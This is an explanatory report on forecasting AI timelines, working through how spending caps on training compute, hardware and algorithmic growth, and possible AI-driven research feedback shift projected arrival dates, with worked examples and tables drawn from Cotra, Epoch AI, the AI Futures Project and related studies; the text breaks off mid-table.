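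In 2010, Costello and colleagues found much less sensitivity to the cap. When they raised the highest possible warming from 20°C to 50°C, the amount worth paying to avoid all climate damage stayed between 3% and 5% of consumption. But they assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only 20% of GDP, and a cap matters most when the harm beyond it is still growing quickly. Weitzman, by contrast, thought warming of 10°C to 20°C might destroy nearly everything.

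This problem affects AI timelines less, because the probability that a capability arrives by a given year can't exceed one. Clipping compute at a cap can't change that probability by more than the share of draws in which the cap binds. That share is close to zero for 2028 and large for the late 2030s if spending keeps its present pace. The cap's effect on average compute isn't limited in this way, so a forecaster should report medians and probabilities instead of means.

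### Ways to soften a cap

A forecaster can ask experts for a range instead of a number. If an expert gives a low and a high value with an 80% chance that the ceiling lies between them, a lognormal distribution through those points has

standard deviation in OOMs = log₁₀(high / low) / 2.56

Epoch AI's range for the 2030 chip ceiling, 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents, implies a standard deviation of 0.51 orders of magnitude and a median of about 90 million, close to the study's own median of 100 million.

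Fitting a curve to an expert's estimates also assigns probabilities to extremes the expert never mentioned. For the exponent that controls how steeply damage rises with temperature, Dietz chose a best estimate of 2 and a 10% chance of exceeding 3. The software fitted a curve with a best estimate of 1.7 and a 1% chance of exceeding 3.8. Someone eliciting a spending cap should show experts the implied 1st and 99th percentiles and ask whether they believe them.

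When experts disagree, averaging their numbers can produce a cap that none of them believes in. If one expects a ceiling near 0.1% of GDP and another expects 10%, the geometric average is 1%. Taking half the simulated draws from each expert keeps both views in the forecast. More research may not settle such disagreements soon. For example, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, note that the "likely" range for climate sensitivity had stayed at 1.5°C to 4.5°C for more than 35 years.

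Some events would remove a ceiling instead of shifting it slightly. A government might mobilise the economy for an AI project, or a new kind of chip might make the CMOS limit irrelevant. A model can include such an event as a yearly chance h, so that

chance the cap has lifted after n years = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

An event with a 2% chance of happening each year has an 18% chance of happening within ten years and a 33% chance within twenty, so forecasters can leave it out of a projection to 2028 but not one to 2046.

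Cromwell's rule covers events that nobody has thought of. It tells forecasters to give a probability of zero only to what is logically impossible, though in practice they can treat a well-tested law of physics the same way. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule follows from how evidence changes a probability:

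odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the cap is wrong

Suppose a company signs contracts that would be 100 times more likely if the spending cap were wrong than if it were right. A forecaster who had given the cap a 1% chance of being wrong should now raise that to about 50%, but one who had given it a zero chance would stay at zero whatever the company signed.

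Following the rule changes the forecast very little. In the 2033 example, clipping at 30.5 leaves no chance of reaching 31 (10³¹ FLOP). Letting 5% of the draws ignore the cap raises that chance to 0.8%, and the median doesn't change.

The width of the ceiling's distribution is itself uncertain, which matters more the further a forecast looks beyond the cap. *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening* (Weitzman, 2012) concludes that the worse the outcome under consideration, the more weight a decision-maker should give to the fatter-tailed possibilities. The same arithmetic applies to ceilings. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 OOMs, the chance that the ceiling is at least ten times its median is 3.8%, compared with 2.3% if the standard deviation is 0.5. The chance that it is at least 30 times its median is 0.9%, about six times the chance with 0.5. Almost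 all of the probability in both cases comes from the wider distribution.

Forecasters can also publish several scenarios. An Epoch AI projection has conservative, median and aggressive scenarios, which differ in how much developers invest in the largest training run and how many models they train. Separate scenarios let readers see the effect of each assumption, which a single blended distribution hides. But without probabilities, readers have to guess how likely each scenario is. Epoch AI's three scenarios also use the same hardware prices and run lengths, so the gap between them understates the uncertainty.

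### A soft cap on training spending

A soft version of Cotra's spending cap needs only a few rules. The numbers below are judgements, and a forecaster who disagrees can replace them one at a time.

1. The largest run of 2026 costs $2.6 billion, the geometric middle of the earlier range of $600 million to $11 billion.
2. The cost grows 2.7x a year at first, and each further factor of ten adds a year to the time the next one takes.
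3. The ceiling has a median of 0.7% of US GDP and a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs. Each simulated future draws one value and keeps it.
4. Each year from 2027 there is a 1% chance that a government mobilises for AI, which triples the ceiling but leaves the growth limit in place.
5. The cost of a run never exceeds a year's GDP.

The median lies between Cotra's 1% of US GDP and the 0.54% implied by Epoch AI's 2023 median. The standard deviation gives an 80% range of 0.16% to 3.1%, which is narrower than Epoch AI's. The bottom of Epoch AI's range was $16 billion, and at current growth the largest run could pass that within a year or two. Tripling the ceiling is a guess at the effect of a serious international rivalry. A peacetime project on Apollo's scale wouldn't need the higher ceiling, since its largest run would cost only about 0.16% of GDP.

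The outer limit in the last rule is hard, but it affects fewer than one draw in 10,000, so its exact position makes almost no difference.

| Chance that the 2040 ceiling is above | Hard cap at 1% | Soft cap, no mobilisation | Soft cap with mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% of GDP | 100% | 77% | 79% |
| 1% | 0 | 38% | 43% |
| 3% | 0 | 10% | 14% |
| 10% | 0 | 1% | 2% |

The growth limit delays the point at which the median cost reaches the median ceiling from early 2031 to early 2033, when both are about $260 billion. This assumes that the cost of the largest run rises in step with a developer's total compute, which is what the lead-time argument is about.

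The median deserves the most scrutiny. Doubling it to 1.4% raises the chance of a ceiling above 3% of GDP before any mobilisation from 10% to 25%, whereas widening the standard deviation to 0.7 OOMs raises it to 18%.

A forecaster can update this cap as spending rises. If a developer spends $100 billion on one run in 2029, about 0.3% of GDP, the forecaster should delete every draw with a ceiling below that level. Ignoring mobilisation, that removes 23% of the draws and raises the chance that the ceiling is above 1% of GDP from 38% to 49%. A hard cap at 1% would not change after the same run.

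## How far do AI timelines move when a cap moves?

Lowering a spending cap tenfold delays most compute-based forecasts by about four years with Cotra's inputs, and by less than two at the growth rates of the mid-2020s. The delay depends on whether a developer can afford the required compute before spending reaches the cap, and on how fast effective compute grows afterwards. The far tail of a forecast is much more sensitive to the cap, because by then little else is growing.

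### The sensitivity rule

A cap has no effect before its binding date, the year in which the spending trend reaches it. If effective compute reaches the threshold before then, raising or lowering the cap slightly does not change the arrival date.

After the binding date, a cap ten times lower means a budget ten times smaller in every year. The model multiplies the budget by FLOP per dollar and by algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute is also ten times smaller. The developer then has to wait for residual growth, the growth in effective compute that continues once spending has hit its cap, to make up the difference:

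delay in years = change in the cap (OOMs) / residual growth (OOMs a year)

In Cotra's model, hardware and algorithms each double every 2.5 years, which is 0.120 OOMs a year for each. The cap itself rises with GDP at 3% a year, or 0.013 OOMs. Cutting the cap from 1% to 0.1% of GDP removes one OOM, so

delay = 1 / (0.120 + 0.120 + 0.013) ≈ 3.9 years

The lower cap also binds earlier, in 2035 instead of 2042. If effective compute would have reached the threshold between those dates under the higher cap, the delay is about half a year for each year after 2035 that it would have done so, reaching its full length in 2042. Like the first worked example, the table starts from 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute in 2025, but it leaves out the caps on hardware and algorithms.

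| Threshold (FLOP) | Reached with a 1% cap | Reached with a 0.1% cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 2035 | 2035 | None |
| 10³² | 2037 | 2039 | 1.3 years |
| 10³³ | 2040 | 2042 | 2.7 years |
| 3 × 10³⁴ | 2044 | 2048 | 3.9 years |
| 10³⁷ | 2054 | 2058 | 3.9 years |

Cotra's median is 2052, well after the cap binds, so the full delay applies. Between 2031, her 10% date, and 2052, her probability of transformative AI rises by an average of 1.9 percentage points a year. A 3.9-year delay would therefore lower her probability of transformative AI by 2052 from 50% to roughly 43%.

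These figures treat the cap as a hard stop. If spending slows gradually as it approaches the cap, as it does in her forecast, a lower cap has a small effect even before it binds. On the saturating curve described earlier (with k = 1), the tenfold cut already causes a delay of two to three months in 2030.

### The same cap at recent growth rates

Effective compute now grows much faster than Cotra assumed, so it makes up a lost order of magnitude (OOM) sooner. If algorithms improve 3x a year, hardware improves 1.35x a year and GDP grows 3% a year, residual growth is 0.477 + 0.130 + 0.013 = 0.62 OOMs a year. A tenfold cut in the cap then adds 1.6 years to the timeline.

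| Change in the 1% cap | Cotra's rates | Recent rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to 0.1% | 3.9 years later | 1.6 years later |
| Cut to 0.5% | 1.2 years later | 6 months later |
| Raised to 1% of world GDP | 2.3 years earlier | 11 months earlier |
| Raised to 6%, the railway peak | 3.1 years earlier | 1.3 years earlier |

Raising a cap has its full effect only on thresholds that effective compute reaches after the new, later date when the cap binds. If a developer could already afford the threshold in 2029, a higher ceiling in 2035 would not help it get there sooner.

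Algorithmic progress accounts for more than three-quarters of the residual growth at recent rates. The second column therefore depends on the assumption that software keeps improving just as fast when compute growth slows, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) disputes.

Spending above the trend can shorten timelines before a cap binds, which raising the cap cannot do. The government project that Berg and Ho modelled, for example, gets ahead of the trend while spending is still well below any cap set as a share of GDP.

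A limit on the growth of chip supply needs a different version of the rule, because the shortfall widens every year instead of staying at a fixed number of OOMs. If the limit arrives some years earlier than expected,

delay = years earlier × (growth before the limit − growth after it) / growth after it

The wafer limit may be close. The 2024 Epoch AI study described earlier implied that AI chips would take about 40% of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2030. Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, updated October 2026) puts the share at around half already, though the two sources may define advanced capacity differently. Starting from half, AI would use all of the advanced wafers in about 20 months if the number of AI processors grew 70% a year and wafer output grew 12%.

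After that, supply would grow about 1.6x a year, with 12% more wafers each year and chips 44% faster. If algorithms also improved 3x a year, effective compute would grow 0.68 OOMs a year, down from 1.04. For each year earlier that the shortage began, later thresholds would then be delayed by about six months.

### The cap on algorithmic gains and the tail after 2060

Cotra set a separate limit on algorithmic gains for each anchor. She reasoned, in a passage Hadshar quotes, that an anchor with a low threshold already assumes learning takes little compute, so researchers have less room to reduce the compute needed.

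This cap has little effect on early dates and a large effect on late ones. When algorithmic gains run out, residual growth roughly halves.

| What still grows | Residual growth (OOMs a year) | Delay from a tenfold lower spending cap |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, algorithms and GDP | 0.254 | 3.9 years |
| Hardware and GDP | 0.133 | 7.5 years |
| GDP only | 0.013 | 78 years |

For example, a forecaster might assume that algorithms can improve by at most three orders of magnitude from their 2020 level. At Cotra's rate, they would reach this hypothetical limit in 2045. The date for reaching a threshold of 10³⁷ FLOP would then move from 2054 to 2063, a longer delay than a tenfold cut in the spending cap causes. Combining the limit with that cut would move the date to 2070.

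The evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹ FLOP, is more sensitive still. If algorithmic gains last until 2065 and hardware gains until 2078, effective compute reaches that level in 2075 with a 1% spending cap. With a 0.1% cap, it is still half an OOM short when hardware gains end, and GDP growth takes another 42 years, until 2120, to close the gap.

A forecaster who checks only the median will miss the effect of the caps, because the median date comes while hardware and algorithms are both still improving. The probability by 2100 depends much more on when they stop. Cotra doubted her own limit on hardware. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she would bet that "effective FLOP per dollar will eventually move past the plateau", perhaps by several orders of magnitude, if a new kind of hardware such as optical computing replaced silicon chips. She also considered her hardware forecast most solid up to about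 2040. A 45-year delay that results from these caps therefore comes from the model's assumptions and is poor evidence about the 22nd century.

The spreadsheet Cotra published with her report does not reproduce her results until the user enters her settings, as Astral Codex Ten warns. By default, it weights the six anchors equally, halves every anchor's compute requirement every two years, and caps algorithmic gains at zero orders of magnitude. It also gives no probability to the compute requirement being higher than every anchor suggests, whereas Cotra gave that 10%.

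A maximum gain of zero, taken literally, means that algorithms never improve. A user who tested the spending cap with those defaults would find a delay of about seven and a half years and might conclude that Cotra's forecast is almost twice as sensitive to the cap as it actually is.

### Tests on published models

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, changed the cap in Cotra's spreadsheet in 2022. He thought 1% of GDP sounded too high and cut it to 0.1%. He also made four other changes:

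- GDP growth fell from 3% to 2% a year.
- The price of computing halved every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5.
- The compute that algorithms need halved every 1.5 years instead of every two to three.
- The weights on the anchors became 20-20-0-20-20-20.

Together these moved the median from 2052 to about 2065. Four of the anchors still gave dates between 2030 and 2070. The long-horizon and evolution anchors mostly gave no transformative AI this century, though the long-horizon anchor gave it a 40% chance by 2100.

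Alexander did not report the median with only the cap changed, so his test doesn't isolate the cap's share of the 13 years. The rule gives a rough estimate. On his inputs, residual growth is 0.201 OOMs a year from algorithms, 0.086 from hardware and 0.009 from GDP, so a tenfold cut in the cap adds about 3.4 years as long as all three continue.

The rest of the shift comes from changes that pull in opposite directions. Faster algorithmic progress makes the date earlier, and slower hardware progress makes it later. The new weights probably matter a good deal. If he listed them in the spreadsheet's order, the evolution anchor went from 10% to 20%, the genome anchor from 10% to nothing, and the lifetime anchor from 5% to 20%, which puts more weight on both the highest and the lowest thresholds.

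In a second test, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute changed the growth rates in Cotra's model, using the persuasion tournament's forecasts for hardware, spending and algorithms. With the superforecasters' medians, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, compared with Cotra's 78% by 2100. The superforecasters' spending forecast never reaches 1% of GDP this century, so the cap has no effect, and the 18-point drop in the 2100 figure comes from slower growth in the inputs.

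Cotra's own range of settings also moved her forecast much further than a cap can on its own. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the results of her conservative, best-guess and aggressive settings:

| Result | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The median under the conservative settings is 2090, about 40 years later than under her best guess. Those settings change many inputs at once, so the gap doesn't show how much any single input contributes.

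*A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI, 2023) takes a similar approach with fewer inputs. A user chooses the compute threshold and the growth rates of spending, hardware and algorithms. Spending growth stops at the uncertain share of world output described earlier. Barnett writes that the model typically gives dates 5 to 45 years away with reasonable inputs.

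The rule shows how much of that range the cap could explain. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the cap spans two orders of magnitude. Moving from one end to the other shifts later dates by 3.3 years at recent growth rates and by eight years at Cotra's.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will automate AI research. One input is a year-by-year projection of the leading developer's compute, whose growth slows over time because of possible limits on chip production, investment and energy, with no single cap. Growth in the number of researchers, another input, slows in the same way.

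The group's earlier projection, in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, had the leading company's compute growing 3.4x a year until December 2027. That rate is the product of 2.25x annual growth in the world's AI compute and 1.5x annual growth in the leader's share of it. The share can't keep growing at that rate, because it would more than triple every three years. Once it stopped growing, the leader's compute would grow only as fast as the world's.

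The December 2025 model comes with a breakdown of what changed. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the date of a "superhuman coder" moved from January 2027 to December 2031. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the work of a company's best programmers much faster and in many copies. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of the five years. A smaller speed-up from AI tools before that date accounts for about two, new parameter estimates for about one, and treating the compute used in experiments as an input for about one. The group corrected an error in January 2026, which moved the new model's dates back slightly.

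That one year is for a gradual slowdown in compute and staff together, over a forecast of about six years. A slowdown that starts in 2030 would have little time to affect a forecast centred on 2031. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates the delay from a compute slowdown directly, with a model in which software progress slows too.

### Fast growth followed by a ceiling

A ceiling changes the shape of a forecast as well as its median. In each simulated future, AI arrives when effective compute crosses the threshold, and nobody knows where the threshold is. The chance of crossing it in a given year depends on how many OOMs developers cover that year:

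chance of arrival in a year = probability per OOM × OOMs covered that year

If growth falls by 40% when spending hits its cap, the yearly chance of reaching the forecast AI milestone also falls by 40%. The remaining probability is spread over more years, so the forecast peaks before the cap binds and has a longer tail afterward.

In an invented example, a forecaster at the start of 2027 thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 20 OOMs, so each OOM has a 5% chance of containing it. Spending grows 2.7x a year and reaches the 1% cap at the start of 2032, while the other inputs grow at recent rates. It would reach a 0.1% cap about 2.4 years earlier.

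| Arrival by the start of | No cap | 1% cap | 0.1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 16% | 16% | 15% |
| 2032 | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| 2035 | 42% | 35% | 30% |
| 2040 | 68% | 51% | 46% |
| 2050 | 100% | 82% | 77% |

With the 1% cap, the cumulative probability rises by 5.2 points a year before 2032 and by 3.1 points a year after it. The tenfold lower cap reduces the cumulative probability by five points in every year from 2032, which is one OOM multiplied by 5% per OOM. The table overstates the probabilities after 2040 because it assumes that progress in hardware and algorithms never slows down.

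Barnett's forecast has this shape. He thought 2029 the single most likely year for transformative AI, yet his median was 2045. His probabilities imply these yearly averages:

| Period | Probability per year |
|---|---|
| 2030–2035 | 3.2 points |
| 2035–2040 | 1.8 points |
| 2040–2045 | 1.4 points |
| 2045–2050 | 0.8 points |
| 2050–2100 | 0.5 points |

The ceiling is only one reason for the decline. Barnett's threshold distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred near 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, so each further order of magnitude adds less probability once effective compute passes the centre. He also allowed for regulation and other delays, which fattens the tail.

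Two widely read essays argue that the window for rapid AI progress closes around 2030. *Situational Awareness*, written in 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimates that AI gains about half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible", but expected growth in each input to slow towards the end of the decade. Training runs costing about a trillion dollars would leave little room for larger budgets. Chip designers can move to specialised chips and low-precision numbers only once. And when much of the world's best technical talent already works on AI, companies can't keep multiplying the number of researchers.

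Todd's article for 80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion with 2026 data. Todd thinks AGI is more likely to arrive while compute and research staff are growing fastest, whereas many people assume that if nobody knows the date, the next five years are about as likely as the five after that. Total AI compute is growing about 3x a year, and he expects that pace to last until at least 2028 and to meet bottlenecks around 2030. He concludes, in what he calls a simplification, that AI will probably either reach AGI by about then or progress much more slowly after that.

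The simplification leaves out a lot of probability in the years between. In the invented example, three-quarters of the probability falls after 2032, even though the yearly chance peaks before then. The window contains most of the probability only if the threshold probably lies within the next five or so orders of magnitude. Todd puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50% and thinks most of the remaining obstacles could push it into the late 2030s, which is a gentler slowdown than "2030 or bust" suggests.

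The slowdown depends on how fast compute grows once budgets stop growing. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, estimates that the compute of frontier training systems has been growing 3.55x a year. It considers a $140 billion system in 2028 borderline plausible, but a $770 billion one in 2030 would require AI to have become far more useful by then. If funding levels off, compute would grow only as fast as hardware price-performance improves, about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022–2028 would then take another 22 years, until about 2050.

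Replies under the post soften that estimate in two ways. One commenter split supply growth into chip production, growing 1.3x a year, and hardware improvement, at 1.2x, for a total of 1.56x, which shortens the repeat from 22 years to 17. Replies also raised the possibility that part of the gap comes from Nvidia's profit margins, which could shrink if demand stopped growing, though removing them would give a one-time saving of at most 2.8 years.

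A second reply argued that progress trails compute by two or three years, because developers need time to learn how to use bigger clusters and to exhaust the ideas they can test on them. A sharp slowdown by 2029 would then become obvious only in 2031 or 2032. Such a lag would delay the forecast's peak but not remove it.

The 2050 date also refers to training compute alone. If algorithms improved 3x a year throughout, effective compute would grow by 6.2 orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2028, and by the same amount again by 2038. The post's slowdown is therefore severe for hardware but only moderate for a forecast based on effective compute, unless algorithms slow down too.

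Funding may also keep growing for longer than these arguments assume. 80,000 Hours accepts that a further hundredfold increase in training compute would cost trillions of dollars, more than Apollo or the Manhattan Project. But frontier AI companies already earn around $100 billion a year, and Todd calculates that their revenue could reach trillions within one to three years on current trends. Developers could then pay for much larger training runs themselves, and chip production would be the limit.

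A forecaster who accepts the cap should expect to move the forecast later if AGI has not arrived by the date the cap binds. In the invented example with a 1% cap, the median as of 2027 is late 2039. If 2032 arrives without AGI, the threshold must lie in the 15 or so orders of magnitude that remain, and the median moves to late 2043. Without the cap, the same five years would move the median only from mid-2036 to early 2039. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project have similarly long tails. Lifland's forecast for an "automated coder", which could replace a company's whole programming staff, has a 10% date in 2027, a median in 2032 and a 90% date in 2085. The model's 90% date was 2062, and he moved it later by judgement.

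### Cap against threshold

Once the cap binds, raising the compute threshold by one order of magnitude delays arrival exactly as much as lowering the cap by one order of magnitude. The threshold matters more because it is far more uncertain, and because it also affects arrival dates that fall before the cap binds, when the cap has no effect.

In Cotra's model, the raw anchor estimates run from 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime to 10⁴¹ for evolution, a range of seventeen orders of magnitude, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The full distribution, which includes the spread around each anchor, covers more than 20, while Epoch AI's 80% range for the spending cap covers two. With Cotra's growth rates and only the spending cap, a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP is reached in 2027 and one of 10⁴¹ in 2070. Moving the cap from one end of Epoch AI's range to the other shifts the later dates by eight years.

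The effect on the width of a forecast is even smaller. Barnett gave the threshold a standard deviation of about three OOMs, and Epoch AI's range for the cap implies about 0.8. If the two are independent, the standard deviation of the gap between them is

√(3² + 0.8²) ≈ 3.1 OOMs

Not knowing the cap therefore widens the forecast by only about 3%. Research that cut the uncertainty about the threshold from three orders of magnitude to two would narrow it by about 30%.

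*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute required for AGI is the hard part of the forecast, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. According to the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, has praised her model, but his main improvement was to replace the biological anchors with his own estimates of the compute needed.

The AI Futures Project now bases the requirement on test results instead of brains. It extends the trend in the length of the software tasks that models can complete, using a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. This removes the evolution anchor and its distant dates, but the forecaster still has to choose how the trend continues and how long a task an automated coder must be able to complete.

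Assumptions about the trend's shape and doubling time move dates more than the compute slowdown does. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing an accelerating trend with a steady exponential one delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the steady trend doubles every four months, as it has since companies scaled up reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful answers), the date is 2030. Slower growth in compute and staffing added about one year to Lifland's superhuman-coder date.

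The cap still affects how much the threshold matters. At recent rates, each extra OOM on the threshold takes a little under a year to cover before the spending cap binds, and about 1.6 years afterwards. Two forecasters who agree on the cap but place the threshold five OOMs apart will forecast dates about five years apart if both thresholds are reached before the cap binds, and about eight years apart if both are reached afterwards.

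## What if capped compute slows software progress, or AI raises its own ceiling?

At recent growth rates, a tenfold lower spending cap delays later arrival dates by about 1.6 years if algorithms keep improving 3x a year regardless of compute. A limit on compute may slow that improvement, because researchers need compute to run experiments on new algorithms. But AI systems that do research could speed it up, and economic growth from AI could pay for more compute.

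### Software progress that follows compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker work out the case in which software progress depends entirely on compute. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in skilled human working time) that an AI system completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

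yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute a developer spends on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much progress extra experiments add, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing λ/β times as fast, measured in OOMs a year. If experiments and training also keep constant shares of the developer's compute, then

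growth of effective compute = (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates since 2019. In this model, that implies the time horizon is a power of effective compute, so their growth rates are proportional. If compute grows by half as many orders of magnitude a year, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

The model's most important assumption is that extra researchers, human or artificial, speed up software progress only if they also get more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge that this rules out a software-only acceleration. They also try a version, still without AI researchers, in which staff contribute to progress and their number keeps growing 1.6x a year after compute growth slows. In that version, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

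### The test and the projection

To check the link between compute and the time horizon, the three researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Algorithms are nearly the same within a family, so differences in time horizon should come from compute. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and fitted a single slope to 30 data points on logarithmic axes. After allowing for differences in starting level between families and benchmarks, that slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The larger Llama models had too little training data for their size, and correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9%.

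This supports the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it isn't evidence for the second. The dispute is over whether new algorithms need more compute, which can't be tested with a family of models that all use the same algorithms.

The projection uses OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, which keeps compute growth close to its past trend until about 2028 and then slows it. AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% reliability because that time horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so more of the growth it needs happens after the slowdown begins.

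The size of the delay depends on which curve is fitted to the data. The data show some signs that the gains from compute shrink as models get larger. A curve that allows for this fits slightly better (R² of 0.972) and puts the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability at seven years instead of two.

Events since then fit the strict rule less well. Up to 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon both grew about 3.3x a year, doubling every seven months. The AI Futures Project estimates that time horizons have doubled every four months, or grown 8x a year, since companies scaled up reinforcement learning. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute purchases are growing only about 4x and 5x a year respectively, so compute alone can't explain the recent speed-up. Reinforcement learning may have given a one-time boost, in which case the rule could hold again later, but forecasters should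 not treat it as a law.

### What this does to the cost of a lower cap

Under the same equations, a spending cap matters more because it also slows software progress. After the cap binds, compute grows only through cheaper hardware (1.35x a year) and a growing economy (3% a year), for a total of 0.143 OOMs a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker set λ/β to 0.95, based on an Epoch AI analysis of OpenAI. At that value, software progress would slow to 0.136 OOMs a year, or 1.4x.

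A tenfold lower cap also costs more than one OOM of effective compute. It removes one OOM of compute and, because developers can run fewer experiments, eventually another 0.95 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency. The delay is

(1 + 0.95) / (0.143 + 0.136) ≈ 7 years

The table compares this with the version that includes staff, which gives research labour a weight of two-thirds and compute one-third.

| What drives software progress | Software growth after the cap binds | Delay from a tenfold lower cap |
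|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the cap affects | 3.0x a year | 1.6 years |
| Compute and staff, with staff growing 1.6x a year | 1.5x a year | 4.1 years |
| Compute alone | 1.4x a year | 7.0 years |

These are long-run values. After the cap binds, software's growth rate would take some years to fall to the new level.

Slower software progress also changes the shape of a forecast. In the earlier invented example, the yearly chance of arrival was 3.1 percentage points after the cap took effect. If software progress depends on compute alone, that chance eventually falls to 1.4 points. A forecaster who thinks software depends on compute therefore has good reason to spend time on the cap, but a rough guess is enough for one who thinks it doesn't.

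### Do better algorithms need bigger runs?

Compute could also limit software progress if new algorithms help only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements to see where the gain came from. The improvements that helped equally at every scale together made training less than 10 times more efficient.

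Most of the gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with Transformers, which nearly all language models now use. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. An LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to a run of about 10²² FLOP, the gap is 352x. The Chinchilla rule for balancing data and parameters adds a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, these two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360x gain that the study accounts for.

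If this is right, forecasters have been counting part of the effect of larger runs as software progress. That part would end when runs stopped growing, even if researchers kept finding ideas at the same pace. Gundlach and colleagues find that, for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic efficiency may have improved only 20x in eleven years, or 1.3x a year, compared with 2.1x a year at the frontier.

The 352x figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. The study also ends in 2023, so it leaves out models trained to reason at length, and it includes no experiments of its own on better training data.

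Evidence on how researchers make discoveries points the other way. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025; not the Matthew Barnett whose forecast appears earlier) lists 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each. Half of them would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Both caps are far tighter than any spending cap in this report.

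Both findings can be true, because inventing an algorithm and benefiting from it are different steps. A small team may find an idea on eight chips that only becomes valuable in a billion-dollar run. Such ideas are also easy to miss because they look unimpressive in small tests. Counting innovations also gives a minor tweak the same weight as the Transformer, so the half of innovations that needed more compute could account for much more than half of the progress. Barnett's evidence gives good reason to doubt that compute is the only input to software progress, but it doesn't show that a cap would leave software growth unchanged.

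### Could AI researchers make up for missing compute?

The strongest challenge to the compute-only model is that AI systems could do the research themselves. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, and those copies find better algorithms. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, counts the need for compute-heavy experiments among the strongest objections to such an explosion.

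The argument turns on the same two exponents as before. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Putting this labour into the second equation in place of E gives, for a fixed stock of chips,

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)

Once compute stops growing, software progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if it is smaller. The value of 0.95 for λ/β is just below the threshold of 1, and the evidence is too weak to distinguish 0.95 from 1.05. A difference that small would hardly matter in the compute-only model, but in this one it determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

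An acceleration would also end. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that each round of AI improvement takes time, because the next system has to be designed, trained and tested. Growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of each round shrinks towards zero, so he expects the fastest phase to end when developers can't shorten the rounds any further.

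How much progress would fit in before then is a judgement call. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. Effective compute has been growing about one OOM a year, so three years of progress is about three OOMs. A gain of that size would outweigh a tenfold difference in the spending cap, if effective compute is already high enough to automate the research.

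### How far labour can replace compute

Whether AI researchers could do this without extra chips depends on how well labour substitutes for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more labour can largely make up for missing compute. If σ is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping. For illustration, suppose labour and compute start with equal weight, and a developer gets 100 times as much research labour with the same number of chips:

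| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
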